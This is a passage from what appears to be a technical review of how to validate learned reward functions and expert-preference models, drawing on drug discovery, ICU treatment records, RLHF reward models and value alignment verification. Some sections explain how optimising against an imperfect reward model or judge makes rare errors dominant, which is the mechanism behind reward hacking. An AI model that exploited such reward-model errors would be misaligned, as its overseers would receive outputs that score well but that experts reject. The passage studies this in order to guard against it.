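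To check *calibration*, researchers group the predictions by stated probability and measure how far each group's average is from the share of choices that went that way. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. If the sides are shuffled, a model that gives every option 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. In the counselling study, a general-purpose model with 87% accuracy had a calibration error of 0.040, slightly lower than the 0.045 and 0.050 of the specialised models with 98% accuracy. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, reflects both confidence and correctness. The specialised models had clearly better Brier scores, at about 0.015 against 0.102 for the general-purpose model (lower is better).

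### Thirty-five chemists at Novartis

The most complete held-out test with working experts comes from drug discovery. Medicinal chemists decide which candidate compounds to make and test next partly by intuition. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) tried to capture that intuition from 35 chemists at Novartis. The chemists saw two compounds at a time and picked the one they would follup in an early search for an oral drug. The researchers deliberately kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and instinctively.

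Two preliminary rounds, with nine chemists in the first and 14 in the second, measured how consistently chemists agreed with each other and with themselves. In each round, every participant judged 200 different pairs, plus 20 repeats in a new order and position. After the first round, chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both compounds had obvious faults, so the researchers filtered out compounds with known problem structures. Fleiss' kappa between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. The filter may have lowered agreement, because it also removed easy pairs in which only one compound was bad. Cohen's kappa for chemists against their own earlier answers averaged 0.60 in the first round and 0.59 in the second, but individuals ranged from 0.16 to 1.

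The main study then collected more than 5,000 answers over several months, showing each pair to only one chemist. The researchers trained a neural network, by minimising log loss, to score each compound from its structure. The difference between two compounds' scores set the predicted probability that a chemist would prefer one to the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model. After each batch of 1,000 answers, the researchers used the network to choose the next pairs, favouring those on which its predictions were least certain.

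In fivefold cross-validation, the AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to above 0.74 with 5,000, and it was still rising when the study ended. The team also kept the preliminary rounds out of training to use as a separate test set. The AUROC on those pairs levelled off at around 0.75 after three batches.

### Judging an AUROC of 0.74

Whether 0.74 is good depends on how predictable the chemists are. They chose the left and right compounds about equally often, so two chemists would agree by chance on close to 50% of pairs. Fleiss' kappas of 0.40 and 0.32 therefore correspond to agreement on about 70% and 66% of pairs.

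By the same reasoning, a self-consistency kappa of 0.6 implies that a chemist repeated about 80% of choices. Yet the percentages that Choung and colleagues list for individual chemists average about 90%. The two sets of figures would be consistent if the percentages counted each mismatched pair as half a match. For a model of one chemist, the accuracy ceiling is between 80% and 89% if repeat agreement is 80%, and between 90% and 95% if it is 90%.

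The Novartis model, however, treated all 35 chemists as one person. It had no way of knowing who was answering, so its limit depends on agreement between chemists. Let $d$ measure how one-sided the chemists' opinion of a pair is, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The AUROC sets two pairs against each other, and for a perfect model the more one-sided of them decides the result. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

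$$A = \frac{1 + \overline{\max(d_1, d_2)}}{2},$$

where the overline is the average over random pairings. If two chemists agree on 66–70% of pairs, $A$ lies somewhere between 0.77 and 0.87, depending on how the disagreement is spread. Against single chemists' answers, a score of 0.75 on the preliminary pairs may be close to the best that any model could do. Had the chemists agreed on 95% of pairs, the limit would have been above 0.97 and the same score would have been poor.

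The cross-validated score of 0.74 is harder to interpret. Most of its pairs were chosen because the model was unsure about them, so they were probably harder than random pairs, and they had only one answer each, so agreement can't be measured. But splitting the pairs at random could have made prediction easier by putting close relatives of a test compound in the training set. The folds also mixed all the chemists, so the score doesn't show how well the model would predict the choices of a chemist who had not taken part.

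The study shows that these chemists' quick choices between compounds of this kind follow a pattern that a model can learn. In a real project, chemists would also know how active each compound is and how the body handles it, and they might choose differently.

The study provides less evidence about why the experts made their choices. The learned scores had correlations below about 0.4 with standard chemical properties, which suggests that the model learned something those properties don't capture. The scores also separated approved drugs from computer-enumerated compounds better than a standard measure of drug-likeness did. But the drugs were larger molecules, and the standard measure did well when the researchers compared only smaller ones. Scores that seem to reflect experts' taste can therefore partly reflect molecular size.

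The study also did not ask the 35 chemists whether they endorsed the resulting rankings. Instead, the authors looked over examples of high- and low-scoring compounds and found them reasonable. Novartis already uses the model to filter compounds without manual review. *E-GuARD*, a 2025 method for detecting compounds that interfere with laboratory tests, uses the model in place of an expert to select computer-generated molecules for training data. Both uses go beyond predicting held-out choices, and a program that searches for high-scoring molecules may find ones that the model wrongly scores highly.

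### Language models on the same pairs

Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, drew 1,000 of the Novartis pairs at random for ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions for language models. They asked each model the same question as the chemists, with the compounds written as text strings. The models' answers were often indistinguishable from random guessing, which on 1,000 pairs means an accuracy within about three percentage points of 50%.

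The same models did well on questions with known answers. On a smaller set of such questions from ChemBench, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best of 19 human experts. Their knowledge of chemistry evidently didn't enable these models to predict which compound a Novartis chemist would pick.

The comparison with the Novartis model is uneven, though, because that model was trained on thousands of the chemists' answers, while the language models had to predict the group's preferences from a short question. Many of the pairs had also been difficult for the Novartis model. The language models date from 2024, several generations ago, so the result is a poor guide to how current ones would perform. Mirza and colleagues suggest training language models on chemists' preferences as a next step.

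They also asked some of the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and found that many were badly calibrated. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 rated its confidence at an average of 4 for the six answers it got wrong and at 1 for the only answer it got right.

### Matching recorded decisions

The usual test on recorded decisions is *action matching*. Researchers infer a reward function from some patients' records, work out the policy that maximises it, and apply that policy to other patients' records. The score is the share of time steps at which the policy's top-ranked action matches the clinician's.

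Held-out prediction measures accuracy, which can be high simply because one action is very common. In the ventilator study by Yu and colleagues, the policy derived from the inferred reward function matched clinicians' ventilation decisions 99.6% of the time. But *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reports that a baseline policy matched them 99.7% of the time. If a patient spends four days on a ventilator, "continue" is the right prediction for almost a hundred hours and the wrong one for a single hour. A policy can therefore match clinicians this often while missing the decision to stop, so the high match rate is no evidence for the inferred reward function.

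Treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care is a harder test because clinicians can vary two treatments, fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used records of 16,502 patients, divided into half-hour steps. They split each treatment into five dose levels, giving 25 possible actions, and held out 20% of the patients for testing.

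A policy trained only to copy clinicians matched 73.7% of the held-out actions. The researchers used it as the starting point for inferring two reward functions, whose policies matched fewer actions, 71.1% and 64.4%. The lower figure is for a reward function that clinicians could read, built on five measurements such as blood pressure and urine output, so making it readable reduced accuracy further. Many of the errors were only one dose level out. The main failures came at high doses, which are rare and so barely affect the overall percentage.

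Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also showed the readable reward function to a practising intensive-care doctor. He agreed with its extremes, which favoured higher blood pressure and urine output, but disagreed with some values in the middle. There it sometimes gave creatinine, a marker of kidney function, more weight than blood pressure, although these treatments do little to change creatinine. His review could catch errors that action matching cannot, but it was one doctor's opinion.

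A low match rate may also come from gaps in the record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Doctors always choose treatment A when blood pressure is low, which is 25% of the time, and treatment B otherwise. If the data omit blood pressure, no model can match more than 75% of the decisions, and a quarter of them look like mistakes even though the doctors are perfectly consistent.

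Benac and colleagues applied a standard method to 1,684 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure and four possible actions. It matched 55% of actions when given only how far into the stay each decision came, and 63% when also given 14 clinical measurements. Adding terms specific to each stay raised the match to about 90%. The method fits these terms to the actions already taken in that stay, so the 90% figure does not measure prediction. With the added terms, the match was slightly higher using time alone (90.2%) than using all the measurements (89.4%), but the correction made by those terms was more than twice as large with time alone. Benac and colleagues use the size of this correction to estimate how much relevant information a dataset may lack, assuming the clinicians chose well.

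Another response is to focus on decisions that are in doubt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, identify situations in which clinicians make very different choices. Matching is most informative in these situations because routine decisions no longer inflate the score, but the maximum achievable score is also lowest there because clinicians disagree.

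### Leaving out unusual treatment

If some recorded decisions are poor, developers may not want a model that predicts them all. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) removed courses of treatment that departed from what most clinicians did. They first inferred one reward function from the treatment of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and another from the treatment of 6,224 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each course of treatment, they calculated how far the clinicians' actions fell short, on average, of the best available action under the relevant function. In the main analysis, they discarded the worst half and inferred the reward function again from the rest. The method scores courses of treatment and does not identify individual clinicians.

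The first check was whether the patient states with the highest rewards moved closer to clinical norms. For low blood pressure, the average blood pressure in those states hardly moved, from 68.6 to 68.8. At another pruning level, their average heart rate rose from 77 to 103 beats a minute, further from normal. The states with the lowest rewards changed more, and one marker of liver damage doubled. That marker barely changed when the researchers discarded courses at random, so the ranking picked out something systematic.

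Bovenzi and colleagues also found that the lowest-ranked courses of treatment tended to end in states with lower rewards. This is weak evidence that those courses were worse, because the rewards come from the same kind of model as the ranking. Death in hospital, an independent measure, showed no link with which courses the method removed in either group of patients. Death is a crude measure of the quality of care, but the result leaves open whether the removed courses were worse or just unusual. They may have suited patients whose condition the record described badly.

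None of these checks tests prediction. To test it, researchers would fit the model to the pruned courses and then predict decisions for a random set of other patients, with the unusual courses left in. Pruning the test set too would raise the match between predicted and actual decisions, because it would remove many of the decisions the model is most likely to get wrong.

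## Why accurate prediction can still produce recommendations experts reject

A reward function can predict held-out choices as well as any model could and still recommend a treatment that the same experts would refuse. Suppose a doctor starts patients on insulin. Every dose in her records, and in every pair of options that researchers show her, is 10 units a day or less. She prefers larger doses up to 10 units, but beyond that the risk of dangerous lows outweighs the benefit. Her true score for a dose of $d$ units is

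$$r(d) = \begin{cases} d/5 & \text{if } d \le 10 \\ (20-d)/5 & \text{if } d > 10. \end{cases}$$

The researchers fit a straight line, $\hat r(d) = d/5$, which rises without limit. Between any two doses up to 10 units, the learned score changes by the same amount as the true score, so under the Bradley–Terry model both predict her choices with the same probabilities. The learned score therefore reaches the accuracy ceiling and matches the true score on log loss and calibration. Splitting the data by patient, doctor or date would not reveal the mistake, because no split contains a dose above 10 units.

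The developers then let the software recommend any dose up to 30 units, and it recommends 30. The learned score is 6 for 30 units and 2 for 10 units, so the model predicts a 98% chance that the doctor would prefer the larger dose. But her own score for 30 units is −2, and there is a 98% chance that she would prefer 10 units.

A few comparisons between 10 and 20 units would have exposed the error, since she would choose 10 units about 88% of the time and the model predicts 12%. If the software could recommend at most 10 units, both functions would give the same advice and the error would do no harm. The failure occurred because the data did not determine the scores above 10 units and the software searched that range. Real records add another problem because they omit some of the information doctors act on.

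### Different reward functions, same choices

A reward function is *non-identifiable* when other functions fit the same choices equally well, however much data the researchers collect. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which functions remain possible for each kind of data. They count this ambiguity as harmless only if every function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The straight line meets this condition with a limit of 10 units but not with a limit of 30.

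Some of the ambiguity never matters. Take any reward function $R$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and add a term that depends only on the two states:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards, and $\Phi$ can be almost any function of the patient's state. The new term adds a bonus when the patient enters a state and subtracts it when the patient leaves. The bonuses cancel over a whole course of treatment, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

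Other ambiguity is harmless in one clinic and dangerous in the next. Suppose a higher dose causes low blood sugar in 10% of a clinic's patients, while leaving the dose alone always scores 0.5. The doctors choose the higher dose. Three quite different attitudes to low blood sugar fit that decision:

| Attitude to low blood sugar | Score if sugar is in range | Score if sugar is low | Average at 10% risk | Average at 30% risk |
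|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Some aversion | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Strong aversion | 2 | −10 | 0.8 | −1.6 |

At the first clinic, the higher dose has an average reward of 0.8 in every row, so recorded decisions can't distinguish the three functions, however many are collected. At a second clinic with frailer patients, where the risk is 30%, the indifferent function still recommends the higher dose, while the other two recommend against it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's outcomes have different probabilities in a new setting, a function that fits decisions in the old one can imply any average reward for that action. The proof assumes that rewards may depend on the outcome as well as the action, as they do here.

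Comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards if experts see outcomes as well as treatments. In theory, unlimited comparisons between stretches of treatment of any length, down to a single step, would determine the reward for everything that can happen to a patient. Unlimited comparisons of whole courses alone would leave open only harmless bonus terms like the one above and the rewards for situations that no patient could reach. Both results depend on experts making mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. An expert who never errs reveals less, because perfect answers show only the order of the options, while the frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart they are. The order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a doctor may rank full control above partial control, and partial control above a dangerous low, but this ranking does not show what risk of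 a low she would accept for full control.

With finite data, even the form of a reward model can affect what it learns. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same preference data and training objective. One computes its score from the language model's internal representation of a reply, and the other from the probability that the language model assigns to the reply's words. The second kind was usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the replies, although it did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. On a puzzle that asks for a round trip visiting every point in a network once, the second kind told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on test cases but generated no valid routes.

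### Regret, and what optimisation does to small errors

*Regret* measures the harm from a wrong reward function. It is the score of the best available policy minus the score of the policy the software recommends, both calculated with the expert's own reward function. In the insulin example, the best dose scores 2 and the recommended dose scores −2, so the regret is 4. Held-out error averages over the cases in the data, but a program that searches for high scores will reach cases outside the data.

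Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a bound that connects the two. They study language models trained against a cheap automated judge in place of experts. Let $h$ be the experts' true score, $r$ the judge's score after correction with some expert labels, and $\rho$ the distribution from which the labelled outputs came. Then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\; C \;\operatorname{Var}_\rho(h - r).$$

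The variance measures how much the judge's error varies across the labelled outputs, and ignores any constant error because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The factor $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio by which the optimised model, the ideal model or any model in between makes an output more common than it was in the labelled data. The theorem requires the labelled data to give a nonzero probability to every output the starting model can produce. It also assumes that training exactly maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it includes that penalty in the regret. In the insulin example, the labelled data give doses above 10 units a probability of zero, so $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

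A simple mathematical model from the same work shows how training can make a rare error common. A program writes good outputs 99% of the time and bad ones 1% of the time. The judge correctly scores good outputs at 0, but gives bad ones +1 when experts would give −1. The judge looks excellent in a random sample because it misjudges only about 1% of the outputs. Training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With $\beta = 5$, bad outputs rise from 1% to 60% of outputs, and with $\beta = 10$ to more than 99%.

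Asking experts to label more of the typical outputs is an inefficient remedy. Suppose the bad outputs come in 100 equally common kinds, and each expert label corrects the judge only on the kind of output labelled. By the formulas that Dandapanthula and colleagues derive, a program optimised at $\beta = 10$ after about 7,100 such labels would still, with 95% probability, produce bad outputs at least 96% of the time. In their alternative, envelope sampling, experts label outputs that an optimised program might come to favour, and about 1,500 labels would be enough to correct every kind. In their experiments on writing clinical notes, correcting the judge with labels on typical outputs left the problem in place, while envelope sampling reduced it. The method assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the experts, which developers usually cannot verify.

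*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a small enough average error in a learned reward function guarantees low regret, if every combination of state and action has some positive probability in the data. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and the error is averaged over the data. How small the error must be depends on how rare the rarest combination is. For a single decision whose rarest option makes up one record in 1,000, an average error of 0.01% of the range of scores guarantees a regret of at most 0.1.

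The other result is that a learned function can have a low average error and still make a bad policy optimal. For any error limit, a function within the limit can do this if the bad policy uses only states and actions that together make up a smaller share of the data than the limit. One such function matches the true function everywhere except on the bad policy's cases, which it gives the highest possible score. Its average error is at most the share of the data that those cases make up. Fluri and colleagues also show that penalising departures from the starting policy, a common safeguard, does not remove the problem in general.

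Developers can instead update the reward model as the policy changes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound in which error on the training data grows with the policy's distance from those data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model at intervals without new labels, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current outputs. The method improved text summaries and chatbot replies. It could not have helped with the insulin doses, because it only reweights existing comparisons and nobody had made the relevant ones.

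### When doctors know more than the record

Missing information can make recommendations wrong even if developers stay within the recorded range. In the example from Benac and colleagues, blood pressure decides between treatments A and B but is missing from the data. Standard inverse reinforcement learning may then conclude that B is always better. A policy that gives everyone B matches 75% of decisions but is wrong for every patient with low blood pressure. If only 5% of patients had low blood pressure, the policy would match 95% of decisions, and doctors would still reject its advice for all of those patients.

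In two of Benac and colleagues' simulations, prediction errors were concentrated at a few decision points. In one, an agent crosses a plane and turns left or right at a fork, depending on a signal that the researchers hid from the learning method. The method matched nearly 100% of the agent's moves elsewhere but only 68% at the fork. In the other, a simulated doctor decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. A model given only the month predicted 88% of the decisions, and its errors clustered around a few months in which the month alone did not determine the choice.

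Benac and colleagues knew what information they had hidden in the chemotherapy simulation, so they could also check whether their correction grew as more was missing. The average correction was 0.54 with one weak predictor missing, 0.91 with more missing and 1.65 when only the month remained. With hospital records, researchers don't know what is missing, and the method cannot identify it. Someone who trusted the records more than the clinicians could also interpret the same mismatch as poor care rather than missing information. To find out which interpretation is right, researchers would have to ask the clinicians what they saw in the patients for whom the model would have chosen differently.

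### Accurate reward models as judges and as teachers

Language-model developers have the most data on what happens after a reward model passes its accuracy test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct reply above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. The paper then compares reward models' accuracy on the benchmark with their results in two uses.

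In *best-of-n selection*, a language model writes several replies and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on sets of 16 replies. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the replies they chose, averaged over tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall.

The other use was reinforcement learning, in which the reward model's scores gradually change the language model itself. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with each of 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Four of the 17 cases show how loosely the benchmark predicted the outcome:

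| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score overall, built from a different chat model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Highest score among those from the trained model's own family | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Much lower score, same family and same kind of data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Lowest score overall | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they are not comparable with each other.)

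The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, some of which the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. But among the 14 that scored about 50 or more, higher scores went with worse results after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of about −0.7. This pattern comes from five reward models, three of which started from a different chat model than the one being trained, and two of which had learned from comparisons on a different mix of prompts. Among the other nine, the benchmark score was almost unrelated to the results. Five is a small number, and all the results come from training a single language model. They also measure correct answers rather than agreement with experts, but they show that a reward model's general accuracy is a poor guide to what it will do in a particular training run.

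*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why an accurate reward model can still lead to poor recommendations. In reinforcement learning, a program produces outputs, a reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The program learns from differences in score between the outputs it already tends to produce. If a reward model scores the three likeliest treatment plans 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and an absurd plan −100, its ranking may be perfect, but the program will learn very slowly to prefer the best of the three. A less accurate reward model that scored the three plans 0, 2 and 1 would quickly move the program away from the worst of them.

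The *reward variance*, the spread of scores over the outputs that the program currently produces, limits how fast training can improve the program. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly, provided the inaccurate model strongly favours a single good output. This second proof assumes that each possible output has its own adjustable probability and that each learning step is calculated exactly, neither of which is true of real language models.

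Their experiments support this. They trained a small language model with five learned reward models, with a "true" reward function, and with a version of the true function that kept its ranking but moved the scores closer together. That last version was 100% accurate, but it improved the true reward more slowly than learned models that ranked only 59–66% of the language model's own outputs correctly. Across the seven reward functions, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. The "true" function was itself a reward model standing in for people, and correlations from seven cases are rough. Accuracy also mattered more in longer training, because gains under the learned models levelled off sooner and could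 reverse.

The problem does not arise in best-of-n selection, for which Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. The same distinction applies to expert recommendations. If the software picks from a fixed list of treatment plans, accuracy on similar plans is the right test. If it trains a policy or searches for new molecules or crystals, held-out accuracy is not enough, and experts must also judge the optimised results.

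### A driving test for values

Held-out pairs are usually just those the dataset happens to contain. Brown and colleagues, whose definition of alignment requires low regret in every situation, instead design questions to expose a misaligned machine. They call this *value alignment verification* and compare it to a driving test. They aim for a short list of questions that an agent passes if and only if it is aligned.

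The analysis begins with an idealised case in which the human can write down a reward function that is a weighted sum of features. The machine's reward function uses the same features with unknown weights, and the machine is rational, meaning it always chooses the best action by its own reward function. Each comparison the machine answers rules out some weights. A test is complete when every set of weights that passes it leads only to policies the human also considers best.

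One of their examples is a robot on a small island. The human gives 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for each step on land and 50 for each step in water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any rational robot that scores the same three features. The robot must prefer going to the goal over walking around on land, and land over water. Hundreds of random held-out pairs might repeat the first comparison without ever including the second.

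The requirement for shared features is serious. In the insulin example, a good test would include a choice between 10 and 30 units. But if the test's designers described doses only by their size, with no feature for the danger of going too high, their scores would also follow a straight line and the software would pass.

Brown and colleagues also prove that, for any tolerance $\epsilon$, a two-query test can determine whether a rational agent's regret stays within $\epsilon$ in every environment in an infinite family. The environments must share the same states and human reward function, but can differ in the available actions, the effects of those actions, the starting conditions and the discount on later rewards.

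The theorem assumes that, for each query, the tester can build an artificial environment with whatever actions and consequences the test requires, and observe the agent's entire policy, meaning its choice in every state. Two queries can therefore contain thousands of answers. The tester must also know the human's reward function exactly. Nobody can build a clinic in which a dose has whatever effect the tester chooses, though a simulator might come close, and few doctors could write down their reward function. The agent's rationality matters because it lets the tester predict behaviour in one environment from behaviour in another. A dosing program that had only learned to copy doctors might not follow any single reward function from one clinic to the next.

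Exact verification is impossible when the tester can see only what the machine would do in a given state, because the machine might act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues therefore also tried approximate tests for the more realistic case in which the human can only answer comparisons. In a driving simulator with a computer standing in for the human, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions selected from 100 answered comparisons. In a pilot with real people's answers, the resulting test was 72% accurate. Its errors may partly reflect how inconsistently people answer.

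### Planting a preference and trying to recover it

When an expert's true preferences aren't known, researchers can also test a method on preferences they have chosen themselves. In a *planted-preference test*, they choose a reward function, have a simulated or real person answer according to it, and check whether the method recovers it. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used this test on a system that learns what people want from a robot. The system keeps a range of possible reward functions, works out the route the robot would take under each, and shows people the pair of routes whose comparison would be most informative. It also changes the surroundings, for example by moving objects on a table, so that the routes differ in more useful ways.

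The 25 participants, recruited on a university campus, answered six comparisons for each method and task. In one task, a robot arm carried coffee across a table, and Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer routes that did not pass over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads, and participants learned that crossing grass might use more energy. The researchers converted these instructions into numerical weights. In the table task, the weights were −2 for each point of the route above electronics, −1 for route length, and −0.1 for points above fruit or accessories.

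The researchers then compared the planted and inferred scores over a grid of possible feature values, including combinations the participants never saw. The median correlation for CRED was 0.97 in the table task and 0.78 in the delivery task. A method that chose from ready-made routes in random surroundings reached 0.75 and 0.57, and one that used its current best guess reached 0.51 and 0.38.

The grid makes a planted-preference test more demanding than held-out prediction. In the insulin example, the learned and true scores have a correlation of 1 for doses from 0 to 10 units, but about −0.75 over an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 30 units. The test would catch this mistake only if its designers extended the grid beyond the doses in the data.

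Participants also may not have used the planted function's exact weights. They were told to avoid electronics, but not that a point above electronics counted twice as much as a unit of route length. Someone who followed the instruction could still have weighed the two differently, which would have lowered the correlation. Tung and colleagues suggest that a few outlying results came from participants who did not follow the instructions, but the test cannot distinguish those cases from failures of the method. Simulated users avoid this problem because they are built to follow the planted weights. With them, and after more questions, the average correlation was 0.98 for the table and 0.91 for deliveries.

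Testing a method on a planted preference removes most of what makes real experts hard to model. The planted score was a weighted sum of features the system already had, so the test could not show what happens when an expert cares about something else. The preference also did not change with experience or depend on knowledge of the table or the roads that the system lacked. A good result shows that a method can recover a preference of the assumed kind from a handful of answers. Finding out whether an endocrinologist's preferences are of that kind requires asking endocrinologists, who can at least review the recommendations and give their opinion.

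## Blinded expert ratings of recommendations

Experts can judge a recommendation regardless of which reward function or policy produced it, so their ratings test a system's optimised output, which held-out prediction does not. But a doctor who distrusts software may mark down a plan she would have accepted from a colleague, and one who helped build the software may rate its plans too favourably. Blinding guards against both biases by hiding whether each option came from the system or a person.

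### From choosing cases to unblinding

Suppose a hospital wants endocrinologists to rate software that recommends insulin doses. The researchers first choose perhaps 60 patients whose records were not used in training. They should do this before looking at the software's recommendations, because otherwise they may unintentionally leave out patients for whom it does badly. A random sample will consist mostly of routine patients, so the researchers may add some with kidney disease or frequent low blood sugar and report the results for those patients separately.

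For each patient, the researchers gather one dose from the software and one from a doctor. The doctor's dose can come from the patient's record, but whoever chose it may have been in a hurry or known something the record omits. A fairer comparison uses a dose recommended by a doctor who is not a rater and who sees only the information the software had. For some patients, the researchers add a deliberately poor option, such as a dose meant for someone else. Raters who do not reject it are either not reading carefully or cannot tell good doses from bad ones with the information on the screen.

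The researchers also remove signs of whether a recommendation came from software or a doctor. Software may recommend 13.7 units where a doctor would write 14, or produce explanations in full sentences where a doctor uses abbreviations. Insulin regimens are fairly easy to disguise because they fit into a plain table of doses and times. Written explanations are harder, and rewriting them all in one style can change what the raters are judging. Researchers can check whether the disguise worked by asking raters at the end to guess where each option came from.

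A computer shuffles the order of the cases and the position of the options, and each rater works alone. Some cases appear twice to measure how consistently each rater judges the same case. The researchers fix the analysis in advance and match options to sources only after all the ratings are in. If they looked earlier, they could stop the study when the software happened to be ahead.

### Acceptable, preferred or chosen first

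The verdict on a recommendation can depend on whether the expert is asked "Is this dose acceptable?", "Which of these doses would you use?" or "What dose would you give?" Suppose the software recommends 14 units and a colleague recommends 12. Before seeing either recommendation, an endocrinologist says she would give 10. She then finds 14 acceptable but prefers 12, so the software passes on the first question and fails on the other two.

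The acceptability question is the best of these for finding dangerous recommendations, but it is easy to pass when many doses are reasonable, and the result depends on how strict the raters are. An acceptance rate of 90% is poor if the same raters accept 98% of their colleagues' doses, so the study needs to include colleagues' doses even when nobody compares them directly with the recommendations.

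Asking raters which option they prefer removes most of the effect of some raters being stricter than others, and it picks up small differences. But the preferred option may still be bad, as the Novartis chemists complained when both compounds in a pair had obvious faults. Asking for a preference also exaggerates trivial differences, because if a rater finds the colleague's dose very slightly better every time, the software scores zero. Allowing the answers "both fine" and "both unacceptable" helps, provided the researchers report them separately.

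The recommendation cannot anchor experts who choose a dose before seeing it. Matching their choice is a strict test, because two good doctors often give different doses. Researchers therefore need to compare how often the software matches a doctor with how often doctors match each other, and to decide beforehand how close two doses must be to count as a match. They can then reveal the recommendation and ask whether the doctor would accept it. If she matched it for 40% of patients but accepts it for 85%, then for 45% of patients she endorses a dose she would not have chosen. She may accept some of these doses because of anchoring, and others because they are good ideas she had not considered.

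### How much 100 ratings are worth

Suppose five endocrinologists each compare the software's dose with a colleague's for 20 patients, and choose the software's dose in 65 of the 100 comparisons. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, and the preference for the software would be clear. But a doctor who favours cautious dosing will repeatedly reject the software's doses if they are aggressive, so her later answers add little information and the true margin of error is wider.

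The *within-rater correlation* $\rho$ measures this clustering. It is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from differences between raters. With $k$ raters who judge $n$ cases each, the ratings carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{kn}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For five raters, 20 cases each and a correlation of 0.2, this is 100/4.8, or about 21. The margin of error grows to about 20 points, so the experts' true preference for the software could be anywhere from about 45% to 85%. A correlation of 0.2 is not extreme. It would arise if the five doctors' long-run rates of choosing the software's dose were 35%, 55%, 65%, 80% and 90%.

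More cases per rater hardly help, while more raters help a lot:

| Raters | Cases each | Total ratings | Equivalent independent ratings | Margin on a 65% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 21 | 20 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 25 | 19 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 56 | 13 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 9 points |

With five raters and a correlation of 0.2, the ratings are equivalent to at most 25 independent ratings, however many cases the raters assess. The margin of 20 points is too narrow, because five people give only a rough idea of how much experts differ. The standard small-sample correction widens it to about 29 points.

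These corrections apply when the researchers want to draw conclusions about other doctors. If no one but these five doctors will ever use the software, only their leanings matter, and the margin of 9 points is about right. Ratings can also cluster by case. If all five doctors rate the same 20 patients, one unusual patient affects five ratings.

### Nine chemists and a dummy program

Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a molecule to simpler ingredients that could react to make it. *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models* (Maziarz, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes RetroChimera, a retrosynthesis program that combines the predictions of two models trained on recorded reactions. Such programs are usually scored on how often they recover the recorded reaction. But chemists can often make a molecule in several ways, so a suggestion that differs from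 the record may be just as good.

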